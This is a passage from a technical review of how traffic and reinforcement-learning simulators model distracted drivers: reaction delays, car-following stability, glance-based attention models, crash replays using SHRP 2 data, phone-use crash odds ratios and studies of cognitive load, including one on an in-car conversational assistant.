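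It also matters whether the driver has learned to live with the delay. A policy trained without a queue and then given one behaves like a person who has no idea that they are slow. A policy trained with the queue can learn to compensate, provided it knows which actions are still waiting. Researchers usually supply them along with the last observed state:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\ a_{t-d},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1})$$

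*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that including the waiting actions in the state turns the delayed problem back into an ordinary one without lowering the best achievable result. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), a standard algorithm that left them out got near-random results on a simple task with a delay of just one step. The drawback of including them is that the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of steps in the delay. With highway-env's five actions and a one-second delay, each traffic situation has 3,125 possible queues of waiting actions at five steps a second, and about 30 billion at fifteen.

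Most of this work aims to make delays harmless, which is the wrong goal for simulating distraction. A policy that has learned to compensate perfectly will keep a longer gap or brake early, and there is little reason to think a driver absorbed in a phone call compensates as skilfully.

### How delay makes a line of cars unstable

Traffic researchers were studying late responses long before reinforcement learning. Rothery, in *Car Following Models*, sets out the classic equation from the 1950s, in which the follower tries to match the leader's speed but acts $T$ seconds late:

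$$\ddot x_f(t+T) = \lambda\left[\dot x_\ell(t) - \dot x_f(t)\right]$$

Here $\dot x_\ell$ and $\dot x_f$ are the speeds of the leader and follower, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the follower responds to the difference between them. With $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, a follower going 2 metres per second faster than the leader brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

Stability depends on the product $\lambda T$. A single follower settles down after a disturbance if $\lambda T < \pi/2$, and does so without any oscillation if $\lambda T \le 1/e$, or about 0.37. For a long line of cars the limit is stricter:

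$$\lambda T < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

*Traffic Dynamics*, a paper from 1959, derived criteria for both cases. To see where the half comes from, let the leader's speed rise and fall with frequency $\omega$. The follower's speed does the same, but the size of the swing changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\omega/\lambda)^2-2(\omega/\lambda)\sin \omega T}}$$

The oscillation shrinks only if $\omega/\lambda > 2\sin\omega T$. Slow oscillations are the hardest to damp, and for them $\sin\omega T$ is nearly $\omega T$, so the condition becomes $\lambda T < 1/2$. Above that limit, every driver amplifies the speed changes of the car in front. A late driver keeps braking after the leader has stopped slowing down, ends up too slow, and then speeds up for too long.

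In Rothery's example, nine cars travel 12 metres apart with $\lambda T = 0.8$. The leader slows by 8 km/h over two seconds and then returns to its original speed. The seventh and eighth cars collide about 24 seconds after the leader starts braking.

Realistic delays are close to the limit beyond which traffic becomes unstable. Data from New York's Lincoln Tunnel suggest a $\lambda$ of about 0.6 per second, so traffic there would be stable only if delays were under 0.83 seconds. *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes* (2025) reports a critical reaction time of about 0.7 seconds in its models, and less in denser traffic. Adding a one-second queue to every car may therefore produce stop-and-go waves and pile-ups that are not caused by distraction. Making the drivers respond more gently would restore stability but also weaken their emergency braking.

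### How anticipation offsets the delay

Real traffic flows better than these limits suggest it should. In dense traffic on German freeways the most common headways are 0.9 to 1 second, about the same as typical reaction times, and some drivers follow at 0.3 seconds. Yet the IDM and similar models crash when given reaction times of around a second, as Treiber and colleagues point out. Their explanation is that people anticipate. Their Human Driver Model can extend the IDM, or another car-following model, in four ways:

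- **Delay.** The gap, the driver's own speed and the closing speed are all $T'$ seconds old. If $T'$ is not a whole number of steps, the program interpolates. With a 0.9-second delay and 0.2-second steps, it averages the values from four and five steps ago. A queue of highway-env actions cannot do the same, because there is nothing halfway between "slow down" and "move left".
- **Estimation errors.** The driver misjudges the gap by about 5% and also misjudges the closing speed. The errors fade over some 20 seconds, so a driver who underestimates the gap now will probably still underestimate it a second later.
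- **Anticipation in time.** The driver projects the old information forward to the present.
- **Anticipation in space.** The driver responds to several cars ahead, not just the nearest.

Leaving out the estimation errors, the projected gap $s'$ and own speed $v'$ are

$$s'(t) = \left[s - T'\Delta v\right]_{t-T'}, \qquad v'(t) = \left[v + T'\dot v\right]_{t-T'}$$

The driver assumes that the closing speed, $\Delta v$, has stayed the same, since people cannot reliably judge how hard another car is braking.

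In the two-car example, suppose the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower has a one-second delay. After 1.5 seconds the gap has shrunk by about 6.75 metres, ignoring any braking by the follower. The follower is responding to the scene at 0.5 seconds, when the gap had shrunk by only 0.75 metres and the cars were closing at 3 metres per second. Projecting that closing speed forward by one second gives an estimate of 3.75 metres, which recovers half of the missing change. During the first second, projection does not help because the follower still sees a leader that has not braked. Only looking further ahead can help during that time, and only if a car beyond the leader brakes first.

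Treiber and colleagues tested a line of 100 cars with a headway of about 1.7 seconds. The lead car slowed gently from 15.3 to 14 metres per second. When drivers watched one car ahead, the line was stable with delays of up to 0.8 seconds. When they watched five, the limit rose to 1.3 seconds, and crashes began only above 1.8 seconds. These drivers could therefore avoid a crash with a delay longer than the headway, unlike in the two-car example, where the leader brakes to a stop without warning.

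The delay $T'$ is awkward for simulating distraction because it also sets how far ahead the driver projects. Raising it from one second to two makes the driver project two seconds ahead, which assumes that people on the phone know exactly how slow they have become. The simulated driver also still watches five cars ahead. A more believable distracted driver would have a longer delay but keep the old projection time, and perhaps watch fewer cars.

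Anticipation also makes delays hard to measure. Kesting and Treiber (2008) fitted car-following models to recordings of real drivers and found that adding a delay made a negligible difference. They conclude that drivers compensate for the delay by anticipating. This is reassuring for studies of ordinary traffic, where a driver can anticipate most of what happens, but a sudden stop gives much less opportunity to anticipate.

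### Recent versions of the Intelligent Driver Model

Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, use an IDM with a fixed delay of 0.9 seconds, the value that best reproduced recordings from a Los Angeles freeway. When the time to collision falls below 3.6 seconds, the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared without delay.

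That is a sensible way to stop attentive drivers from crashing unrealistically, but it would defeat the purpose of simulating phone use. In the two-car example, with the leader braking at 6 metres per second squared, the switch operates after about 1.45 seconds. A driver with a two-second delay would stop 14 metres short of the leader instead of hitting it. Any delay longer than 1.45 seconds would give the same result, so a very distracted driver would be indistinguishable from a slightly slow one in the simulation.

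Ma, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Varying Reaction Times with RNN*, let the delay vary during the drive. They estimated it from freeway recordings by finding the lag at which changes in headway best matched later changes in acceleration, and trained a neural network to predict that lag. Most estimates were between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds. With anticipation included, their model reproduced the positions of 330 cars somewhat better than the plain IDM, with a mean squared error of 29.75 against 34.37. The varying delay may not explain all of the improvement, because they also refitted the other parameters for each reaction time. The preferred headway, for instance, went from 1.25 seconds in the plain IDM to between 2.2 and 3 seconds.

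### Reaction-time settings in SUMO

In the traffic simulator SUMO, the `actionStepLength` setting controls how often a driver makes decisions. A driver with a value of one second decides once a second, even if the simulation updates ten times as often. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* page explains that this is not a "true" reaction time, because each decision uses the traffic situation from just one simulation step earlier. The setting works like highway-env's decision rate, so a value of one second delays the driver's response by about half a second on average. Treiber and colleagues found the same relationship in their simulations, where updating every two seconds had about the same effect as a one-second reaction time.

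Another SUMO setting, `tau`, is the driver's preferred minimum headway, like $T$ in the IDM. Raising it makes the driver safer. Setting it below the reaction time can cause hard braking or collisions.

SUMO models impaired drivers with an awareness level from 0.1 to 1. According to its *Driver State* page, lower awareness adds errors to the perceived gap and closing speed. It also lengthens the time between decisions, but only if the user raises `maximalReactionTime` above its default, which is the normal decision interval. If the normal interval is 0.2 seconds and the maximum is 2 seconds, a driver with an awareness of 0.5 decides every 1.2 seconds.

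Low awareness also makes the driver miss small changes. At an awareness of 0.5 and a gap of 37.5 metres, the driver notices a change in closing speed only once it exceeds about 1.9 metres per second. Ignoring random errors, the change reaches that threshold in 0.3 seconds if the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but takes nearly 2 seconds if it brakes at 1. The delay therefore depends on the event, even though the user sets no reaction time. A plain queue cannot produce this kind of delay.

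SUMO also includes an extended IDM with its own settings for reaction time and perception errors, as Jakob mentions in *Human reaction time in the IDM car-following model* on the project's mailing list.

### Fixed delays, random delays and the long tail

Car-following models typically use a constant delay, according to *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024), although fitted values vary greatly between studies, even for the same model. A simulation can instead draw the delay at random, once for each driver or repeatedly during the run, or calculate it from the driver's workload. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019), for example, draws each driver's reaction time from a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.2 seconds.

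A mean does not reveal how many drivers will crash. In the two-car example, suppose nine delays in ten are 0.8 seconds and the tenth is 2.8 seconds. The mean is exactly one second. A fixed one-second delay never causes a collision, but the 2.8-second delay always does, at a closing speed of about 60 km/h if both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared. How often that happens depends on when the program draws the delay:

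| How the program sets the delay | Collisions in the two-car example |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 s | None |
| Drawn once per driver | The same 10% of drivers, every time |
| Drawn for each braking event | 10% of events, involving any driver |
| Drawn at every 0.2 s step | About 1 event in 10,000 |

Over ten such events, 10% of drivers would crash if each driver kept the same delay, but 65% would crash at least once if the program drew a new delay for every event.

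Drawing a new delay at every step almost eliminates the danger of braking too late. The follower sends a new braking command every 0.2 seconds, and the car brakes when the first one arrives, so it brakes too late only if the follower draws the long delay four times in a row. A programmer who wants occasional slow responses should therefore keep each delay for a whole event or phone call.

Kesting and Treiber give some support for varying each driver's delay over time. They attribute a large part of their models' errors to changes in each driver's behaviour from moment to moment, rather than to differences between drivers. However, this finding applies to car-following behaviour in general, not just to reaction times.

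There is less evidence about how long the longest delays should be. Night-time response times in Dozza's study went up to 2.88 seconds, so the 2.8-second delay in the example is plausible. Recordings of ordinary following are a poor source of evidence for such delays. Ma and colleagues fitted a single lag to each ten-second stretch of driving, which can easily hide one very late response among several seconds of normal ones.

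## Phone use as time spent looking away from the road

A camera pointed at the driver's face shows when each glance at a phone starts and ends, so glances are a better source of lapse lengths than recordings of ordinary car-following. They also suggest another way to program the lapse, because a person reading a text keeps driving without new information about the road. They steer and use the pedals based on where they last saw the traffic and how it has probably moved since. The longer they read, the less reliable this estimate becomes, and at some point they look up.

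### Driving on an ageing estimate

Pekkanen, Lappi and colleagues (2018), in *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention*, turned this account into a working model of a driver following another car. The simulated driver estimates three quantities: its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. The program stores the estimate as 512 guesses, each a complete set of values, and repeats four steps every tenth of a second:

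1. It moves each guess forward in time. The driver cannot know what the leader will do, so each guess gets a random acceleration for the leader, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 metres per second squared.
2. If the driver is looking at the road, the program compares the guesses with what the driver sees, including the width of the leader's image and its looming, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit. If the driver is not looking, only the sense of its own speed remains.
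3. It feeds each guess into the IDM, which returns an acceleration, and the car carries out the average.
4. It measures how widely the 512 accelerations are spread. If their standard deviation exceeds a threshold, the driver looks at the road for 0.3 seconds.

Drivers look at the road when they are uncertain about what to do, not when they are uncertain about where the other car is. A driver 200 metres behind may have only a rough idea of the gap, but nearly every guess leads to the same action, so the driver doesn't need to look.

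The guesses drift apart quickly. Counting only the leader's unknown accelerations, the standard deviation of the leader's speed reaches 1.3 metres per second after one second without looking, 1.8 after two and 2.5 after four. How much this matters depends on the time headway, $h$. For a driver at its preferred gap and well below its desired speed, the IDM responds to each metre per second of closing speed with extra braking of about

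$$\frac{1}{h}\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

Pekkanen and colleagues set $a/b$ to 0.6. After two seconds without looking, the driver's uncertainty about how hard to brake is therefore about 0.9 metres per second squared at a 1.5-second headway and half that at a three-second headway. A driver who leaves more room can look away for longer before reaching the same threshold.

To see whether people behave this way, the researchers had 40 drivers follow a car along an airport runway in Helsinki, and 37 of them also did the task in virtual reality. A screen hid the car ahead until the driver pressed a button, which cleared the view for 0.3 seconds. The researchers asked drivers to follow as they would on a crowded highway, but to take as few glances as possible. Drivers who kept longer headways went longer between glances, with a correlation of 0.76 on the runway. The time without a view was roughly the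 headway minus one second.

The model produced the same relationship when the researchers varied only the preferred headway. This is good evidence for the model because they had not built the relationship in. The model's match to each driver's typical headway and glance interval is weaker evidence, since they chose three parameters per driver to achieve it. Within a single runway drive, the typical correlation between glances and headway was also higher for simulated drivers (0.65) than for real ones (0.15).

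The task was not much like texting, either. The participants had nothing to read, and their typical headway on the runway was 4.1 seconds, whereas drivers usually keep well under three seconds on the kind of road the participants had to imagine. Pekkanen and colleagues suspect that participants left longer gaps because they went without a view for longer than they would dare to in traffic.

### Weighing the screen against the road

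In Pekkanen and colleagues' model, the driver looks away from the road by default. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty* (Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta, 2020) adds a reason to look away, which is a search task on a small display. Its program has three parts, and each learns its own policy by reinforcement learning. The first steers the car and loses reward when the car leaves the lane. The second searches the display for a target and earns a reward for finding it. The third, a supervisor, decides whether the driver looks at the road or the display, and is trained to maximise the sum of the two rewards.

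While the eyes are on the display, the driver keeps steering from a belief about where the car is in its lane, and that belief becomes less certain. The supervisor has no direct access to the lane or the display and receives only each task's expected future reward. The expected reward from driving falls as this uncertainty grows, and when it has fallen far enough, the best choice is to look back at the road. Glance lengths result from this trade-off and don't have to be programmed.

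Jokinen and colleagues compared the model with 12 people in a driving simulator, who searched for a three-letter code among six or nine items while driving at 60 or 120 km/h. Their glances lasted about a second, and about 0.2 seconds longer with nine items than with six. The model correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 52 of 60 comparisons between conditions, on measures including glance duration, search time and lane position. Its glance durations were off by 0.33 seconds on average, about a third of a typical glance.

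A newer version of the model can handle bends, changing speeds and lane-centring assistance. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, set its parameters using the simulator data and then applied it unchanged to 27,676 touchscreen sequences recorded by more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars in 2022 and 2023. In both the model and the recordings, drivers took shorter glances at higher speeds and longer ones with lane-centring switched on. The reported fit is high ($R^2$ = 0.97) but appears to rest on only six averages, one for each of three speed ranges with and without lane-centring. The reported error of 1.7, if measured in seconds, is longer than a typical glance.

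The glances are optimal only for the rewards that the researchers chose. In the 2025 model, they tuned the weight on the driving reward to five, and with a smaller weight the optimal driver would read for longer. Neither version includes other traffic, so the simulated driver looks up in case the car is drifting out of its lane, but never in case the car in front is braking.

### Replaying a crash with different glances

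For rear-end crashes, researchers can borrow the traffic from real events. "What-if" simulation takes a recorded crash or near-crash, removes what the driver did and calculates what would have happened if the driver had been looking somewhere else. Bärgman, Lisovskaja and colleagues (2015), in *How does glance behavior influence crash and injury risk?*, applied it to 37 crashes and 186 near-crashes from SHRP 2, a US naturalistic driving study with more than 3,000 drivers. In every event, the driver's car had come into conflict with the car ahead. The method works as follows:

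1. Find the moment when the driver visibly reacted, and hold the car's speed constant from then on. This removes the original braking.
2. For each possible moment at which the driver could start to brake, apply a constant 8 metres per second squared and calculate whether the cars collide, and how fast.
3. Find the anchor point, the moment when the time to collision first falls to 10 seconds. Assume that the driver was glancing about as usual until then, and that any glance already under way runs to its end.
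4. Draw the driver's state at the anchor point from measured glances. Either the eyes are on the road, or some random part of an off-road glance remains.
5. Start the braking 0.4 seconds after the eyes return to the road.

The crash probability for the event is then

$$\int_0^\infty C(t)\,h(t)\,dt$$

where $h(t)$ is the probability density of the driver starting to brake at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is 1 if braking at that time is too late to avoid a crash and 0 otherwise.

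The two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and 37.5 metres apart when the leader starts braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. The time to collision falls to 10 seconds about 0.6 seconds later, when the following driver may be partway through a two-second glance at a phone.

| Part of the glance still to come | Follower brakes, after leader starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 s | Stops 25 m short |
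| 0.5 s | 1.5 s | Stops 13 m short |
| 1 s | 2.0 s | Stops 0.3 m short |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 s | Collides at 44 km/h |
| 2 s | 3.0 s | Collides at 61 km/h |

In this example, every glance away from the road lasts two seconds, and the anchor point is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The cars collide if more than about 1.01 seconds of the glance remain at that point, which happens in 49% of cases. If the driver's eyes are on the road 30% of the time, the overall crash probability is 0.7 × 0.49, or about 34%.

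A two-second action delay would be much harsher. It applies in full to every response, so all of these events would end in the 61 km/h collision.

### What the replays found

Bärgman and colleagues ran all 223 events with four sets of glances. One came from the same drivers' ordinary driving, when they looked at the road ahead about 80% of the time. Another came from a 1988 experiment on tuning a car radio by hand, and the researchers assumed that drivers doing this looked at the road ahead 30% of the time. The other two were altered versions of the radio glances.

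| Glances | Mean crash probability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1.8% |
| Radio tuning | 8.0% |
| Radio tuning, without glances of 2 s or more | 5.0% |
| Radio tuning, every glance 10% longer | 9.3% |

Removing the long glances cuts the crash probability by 38%, but a crash remains nearly three times as likely as in ordinary driving because the driver still looks away for 70% of the task. A simulation that reproduces the longest glances but not the total time looking away will therefore miss much of the risk.

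Even the 37 real crashes rarely recur when simulated with ordinary glances, and in 95% of them the crash probability was below 7.2%. This suggests that a crash requires an unlucky combination of a braking car and a badly timed glance, and that near-crashes differ from crashes mainly by chance.

The absolute probabilities depend heavily on the anchor point. Moving it to a time to collision of five seconds would raise the share of collisions in the worked case from 49% to 75%. In the full set of events, the same change more than doubled the estimated risk of serious injury but did not change the ranking of the tasks. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing tasks than for predicting how many drivers will crash.

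Lee, Lee and colleagues also found a large effect of radio tuning. In their simulations, which used 34 SHRP 2 crashes and 2,475 routine braking events, radio-tuning glances led to 2.85 to 5 times as many crashes as ordinary driving.

Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017) found in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* that the estimated benefit of safety systems changed greatly with the choice of driver model but little with the choice of glance distribution. This is consistent with the radio results, because a glance distribution can raise the number of crashes by a similar proportion with and without a system. The finding suggests that how the simulated driver responds after looking up deserves at least as much attention as how long the driver looks away.

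### Crash odds for texting, dialling and reaching

Naturalistic studies can also measure risk without simulating anything, by comparing phone use just before crashes with phone use in ordinary driving. If a driver was texting in a share $p_1$ of the crashes and a share $p_0$ of the ordinary segments, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

A value of 1 means that texting is no more common before crashes than at other times. Because crashes are rare, a value of 2 means that the crash risk is roughly twice as high during texting.

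The 100-Car study was an early project of this type. Virginia Tech (2009) reports its results for cars, counting both crashes and near-crashes. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) had enough SHRP 2 data to use only crashes, 905 in total. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) also used SHRP 2 data, and compared the six seconds before each of 566 crashes with up to four segments of the same person driving in similar conditions.

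| Task | Virginia Tech | Dingus and colleagues | Owens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | – | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Dialling | 2.8 | 12.2 | – |
| Reaching for a phone or other object | 1.4 | 4.8 | – |
| Browsing | – | 2.7 | – |
| All visual and manual phone use | – | – | 1.8 |

The two texting figures come from the same naturalistic study but differ almost threefold, which seems to be largely because the researchers compared the crashes with different kinds of driving. Dingus and colleagues used "model driving", in which the driver was alert, sober and not visibly distracted, and did not adjust for other differences. People who text may also drive faster or be younger, and the odds ratio includes any such effects. Owens and colleagues compared each driver's crashes with the same driver's other driving at a similar time of day and speed and in similar weather.

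Owens and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the 100-Car data that matched each event with driving by the same driver in similar circumstances. This matching lowered the odds ratio for complex secondary tasks from 3.1 to 2.1, and for moderately complex tasks from 2.1 to 1.3.

Driving experience also affects crash risk. In *Distracted driving and risk of road crashes among novice and experienced drivers*, Klauer and colleagues followed 42 newly licensed teenagers and found an odds ratio of 8.3 for dialling, with a wide 95% confidence interval (2.8 to 24.4).

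Owens and colleagues' odds ratio for visual and manual phone use rises from 1.8 for all crashes to 7.8 for rear-end crashes, the type most relevant to a car-following simulation. The increase makes sense, since the full set includes crashes in which the phone user may have played little part. But the rear-end figure is one of the least certain, and its interval, from 1.7 to 36.6, is wide enough to be compatible with almost any plausible simulated driver.

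Their odds ratio for running off the road is 3.2, so a simulated texter should sometimes leave the lane as well. In a driving simulator study by Pavlidis, Dcosta and colleagues (2016), *Dissecting Driver Behaviors Under Cognitive, Emotional, Sensorimotor, and Mixed Stressors*, 59 people strayed further from the centre of the lane while texting, but not when the distraction was purely mental. HMIway-env's automatic steering prevents this drifting, but a simulated driver can reproduce it by steering from an outdated estimate of its lane position.

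### How often, how long and when

Odds ratios are useful for checking a finished simulation, but a programmer cannot derive its settings from them. The settings depend on how often a driver picks up the phone, how long each use lasts, and how the driver's eyes move between phone and road during that time.

Phone records can show how often drivers text and call. *Drivers' Braking Behavior Affected by Cognitive Distractions* cites a study by Atwood and colleagues of 557 US drivers, who averaged 1.6 texts and 1.2 calls per hour of driving. Such records miss browsing and maps, so the true number of episodes of phone use is probably higher. In-car video captures some of what the records miss. *Relationship of near-crash/crash risk to time spent on a cell phone* reports that drivers interacted with a phone for 11.7% of their driving time, including 6.5% talking and 3.7% just holding the phone.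 Everything else, including dialling and texting, took up only about 1.5% of driving time.

The Mercedes-Benz recordings offer a rough guide to the length of an episode. The median touchscreen sequence lasted 11.4 seconds and included five interactions. A phone may hold a driver's attention for longer than a car's own screen, so this estimate needs checking against video of phone use. The IIHS phone data from 2026 is newer but does not include glances.

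Most glances within an episode are short. Jokinen and colleagues' 2020 paper cites an established model in which drivers keep off-road glances between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the traffic. The total time spent looking away can be much longer when texting. *The link between texting and motor vehicle collision frequency* cites a Virginia Tech finding that texting drivers looked away from the road for 4.6 seconds out of six. That figure comes from truck drivers and may combine several glances, so simulating it as a single 4.6-second lapse could greatly exaggerate the danger.

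HMIway-env's mildly distracted driver, with lapses averaging 0.25 seconds, is distracted for 20% of the time, which is about how much ordinary drivers in Bärgman and colleagues' data looked away from the road ahead. Its heavily distracted driver, with lapses averaging one second, is distracted for 80% of the time. That is close to the truck drivers' 77%, but their figure covers only the time they were texting, whereas the simulated driver is this distracted for the whole trip.

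The average lapse of one second is realistic for a glance, but the spread around it is not. In Jokinen and colleagues' 2025 model, moving the eyes to the display and back takes 0.4 seconds. Yet 36% of the heavily distracted driver's lapses and 96% of the mildly distracted driver's last 0.4 seconds or less, which would leave no time to read anything.

The frequency of lapses is even further off. If a text takes 10 seconds and the driver looks away for seven of them in one-second glances, 1.6 texts an hour produce about 11 glances. Both HMIway-env drivers have 2,880 lapses an hour. Even if real drivers used their phones ten times as often as the records suggest, their glances would come in bursts, with minutes of normal driving in between.

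These differences do not always show up in a single braking event. In the worked case, with the same 0.4-second response and "keep speed" as the repeated action, the heavily distracted driver would crash about a third of the time, almost the same rate as the driver taking two-second glances. The mildly distracted driver would crash about three times in 10,000. Over a whole trip, however, the texting driver is at higher risk for seconds at a time, while the heavily distracted HMIway-env driver is at higher risk throughout.

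A more realistic program would randomly draw when each phone episode starts and how long it lasts, then randomly draw alternating off-road and on-road glances within it. With one-second glances away and eyes on the road for 30% of the episode, the glances back at the road would average 0.43 seconds. An alert system could then learn that a glance at a phone makes another in the next few seconds much more likely. HMIway-env's published settings contain no such pattern.

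### Drivers who choose their moment

Random draws still don't account for the driver's own judgement. People tend to pick up the phone when they think they can do so safely, and they often adjust their driving to allow for it. *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* describes evidence that drivers slow down or pause a conversation when driving gets demanding. In the study of time spent on phones, speeds around the start of a call were 5 to 6 mph lower than at other times. Bärgman and colleagues cite findings that drivers rarely look away when they are closing on the car ahead.

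*Mobile Phone Use in a Car-Following Situation* is a driving-simulator study of texting by hand and by voice. Drivers sensed that their risk had gone up and tried to compensate. Most were young and fairly inexperienced, and they drove only on urban roads.

In the worked case, increasing the headway from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds cuts the share of two-second glances that end in a collision from 49% to about 18%. Some glances still end in a collision, partly because the method assumes that the driver's glances stay normal until the time to collision falls to 10 seconds, which takes longer from a larger gap.

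In the study of time spent on phones, reaching for, answering or dialling a phone nearly tripled the risk of a crash or near-crash, but drivers who spent more time on their phones did not have a higher risk overall. They may have compensated by choosing more carefully when to use their phones, or they may have differed from other drivers in some way that the study did not capture.

The models include only part of this behaviour. Pekkanen and colleagues' simulated driver looks up sooner when the gap is short, but never drops back to free up time for a phone. Jokinen and colleagues' 2025 driver shortens its glances at the screen on bends and lengthens them when lane-centring is on, so it uses some of the safety margin from the assistance to read the screen. In both models, the researchers choose when to give the driver something else to look at, and the driver then decides when to look back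 at the road.

Self-regulation also makes crash odds harder to use as a target. Suppose a programmer scatters phone glances at random through a simulated drive and adjusts their length until texting multiplies the crash risk by 2.2, as Owens and colleagues found. The real drivers behind that figure may have left larger gaps or waited for a quiet moment to text, and matching them on speed and weather removes only some of this effect. A simulated driver who takes no such precautions would reach the same risk with shorter glances than real drivers take. An alert system trained on that driver would have too little practice with the long glances it most needs to interrupt.

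## Conversation and mental load: why one fixed delay does not fit

Drivers on a hands-free call may watch the road throughout, so a camera cannot time their lapses in attention as it can time glances at a phone. Researchers must infer the effect of talking from how late drivers respond. The delay depends on what drivers are responding to and how far away it is.

### The study behind HMIway-env's claim

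DeCastro and colleagues cite only one work for HMIway-env's delays from conversation and load, Chan and Singhal's *The emotional side of cognitive distraction* (2013). Nobody in that study held a conversation, and the researchers reported no braking times. The paper is also a chapter of Chan's doctoral thesis, *Brain and behavioural reflections of distracted driving associated with emotion processing* (2016).

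Thirty students drove a desktop simulator past billboards that each showed one word. Some words were neutral ("pencil"), some negative ("cancer") and some positive ("joy"). A few were animal names, and drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. Afterwards they took a surprise memory test.

Drivers slowed down as they passed emotional words, and after a positive word they were still driving more slowly when the next billboard came into view. They pressed the button fastest when the animal names appeared among positive words and slowest among negative ones. They also remembered more negative words than positive or neutral ones.

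This is reasonable evidence that the emotional content of a distraction affects driving, so an argument and a chat about the weather may well have different effects. But a programmer cannot use it to work out how late a driver will brake. Participants pressed the button in response to the billboards, not to anything on the road, and reading a billboard is a visual distraction as well as a mental one. A follow-up experiment in the same thesis used spoken words, so participants didn't have to look away from the road, but they only listened to single words. Negative words again made them drive more slowly, whereas a distracted HMIway-env driver whose last action was "speed up" keeps accelerating.

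### Automatic and deliberate responses

The cognitive control hypothesis is a more useful starting point. Engström, Markkula and Victor (2017) set it out in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance* after reviewing the experiments. The hypothesis is that cognitive load impairs the parts of driving that need cognitive control, which is the deliberate mental effort people need for unfamiliar or unpredictable tasks, but does not affect the automatic parts.

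A response becomes automatic with practice if the same cue nearly always requires the same action. Strong looming, the rapid growth of a car's image as a driver closes in on it, is such a cue because a driver who ignores it will hit the car. Drivers often see brake lights without needing to brake, so their response to brake lights does not become automatic. A phone conversation should therefore delay a driver's response to brake lights but not to strong looming.

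*Mind off driving* (Nilsson, 2018) describes two experiments that fit this prediction. Muttart and colleagues switched off the brake lights of the car ahead in a driving simulator. A mental task delayed drivers' responses when other traffic gave a clue that the car was about to slow, but not when looming was the only cue. Baumann and colleagues hid an obstacle behind a bend and found that a mental task delayed drivers' responses only if a warning sign had announced it. The loaded drivers seem to have lost some of the warning's benefit, but they could still respond to the obstacle itself.

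Mental load can change drivers' decisions as well as delay their responses, and no response-time setting would reproduce that change. On a test track, Cooper and colleagues studied the gaps in traffic that drivers accepted when turning left. On a dry surface, drivers accepted the same gaps with or without a mental task. On a wet surface, drivers without the task waited for longer gaps, while those with it accepted the same gaps as on the dry surface.

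The weak point of the hypothesis is that nobody has a validated way to measure how much cognitive control a driving task needs. Without one, researchers could call a response automatic just because load didn't slow it, which would be circular. To avoid this, they need to judge in advance how practised and consistent the response is. They can reasonably do that for responses to looming and brake lights, but perhaps not for merging or crossing a busy junction.

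### The Detection Response Task

Many measurements of cognitive load in driving come from the Detection Response Task (DRT), an internationally standardized test described in *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018). Every three to five seconds the driver receives a signal, such as a light, sound or vibration, and responds by pressing a button attached to a finger. Slower presses and more missed signals indicate a higher load.

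In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the consultancy Exponent and from Google tested Google's own voice assistant, Gemini Live, on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 drivers and excluded six. Drivers had to respond when a device on their collarbone vibrated, and no response within 2.5 seconds counted as a miss. For comparison, the drivers also made hands-free calls and did a hard memory task, checking sums while memorizing words.

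| Task while driving | Signals missed |
|---|---|
| Following directions on a screen | 29% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% |
| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43% |
| Single question to Gemini Live | 45% |
| Memory task | 52% |

Average response times rose from 886 milliseconds with directions alone to 989 in the longer Gemini conversations and 1,034 in the memory task. Talking to Gemini appears to be about as demanding as talking to a person, and the load did not increase as the conversation went on.

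These numbers do not measure how often drivers miss a braking car. A simulated driver who missed 43% of braking cars during a phone call would crash constantly, and even the drivers who were only following directions missed more than a quarter of the vibrations. A vibration on the collarbone is unfamiliar and harmless, so noticing it takes deliberate attention and a driver can safely ignore it.

*Effects of cognitive load on response time* (Nilsson, Ljung Aust and colleagues, 2018) tested whether DRT results carry over to an emergency. It used the n-back task, in which people hear a series of items and have to remember the one from one or two places earlier. In the first experiment, 16 people did the task while driving a simulator, and their DRT responses slowed as it got harder. In the second, 24 people drove a moving simulator along a rural road for about 40 minutes, until a car overtook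 them and suddenly braked. The n-back task had no effect on how quickly they released the accelerator or braked.

This result is good evidence against converting DRT times into braking delays, but weaker evidence that load has no effect on emergency braking. Each driver encountered the braking car under only one condition. If the researchers split the 24 drivers evenly among no task and two levels of task difficulty, each group had only eight drivers, and a delay of a tenth of a second could easily go undetected.

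### A delay that grows with headway

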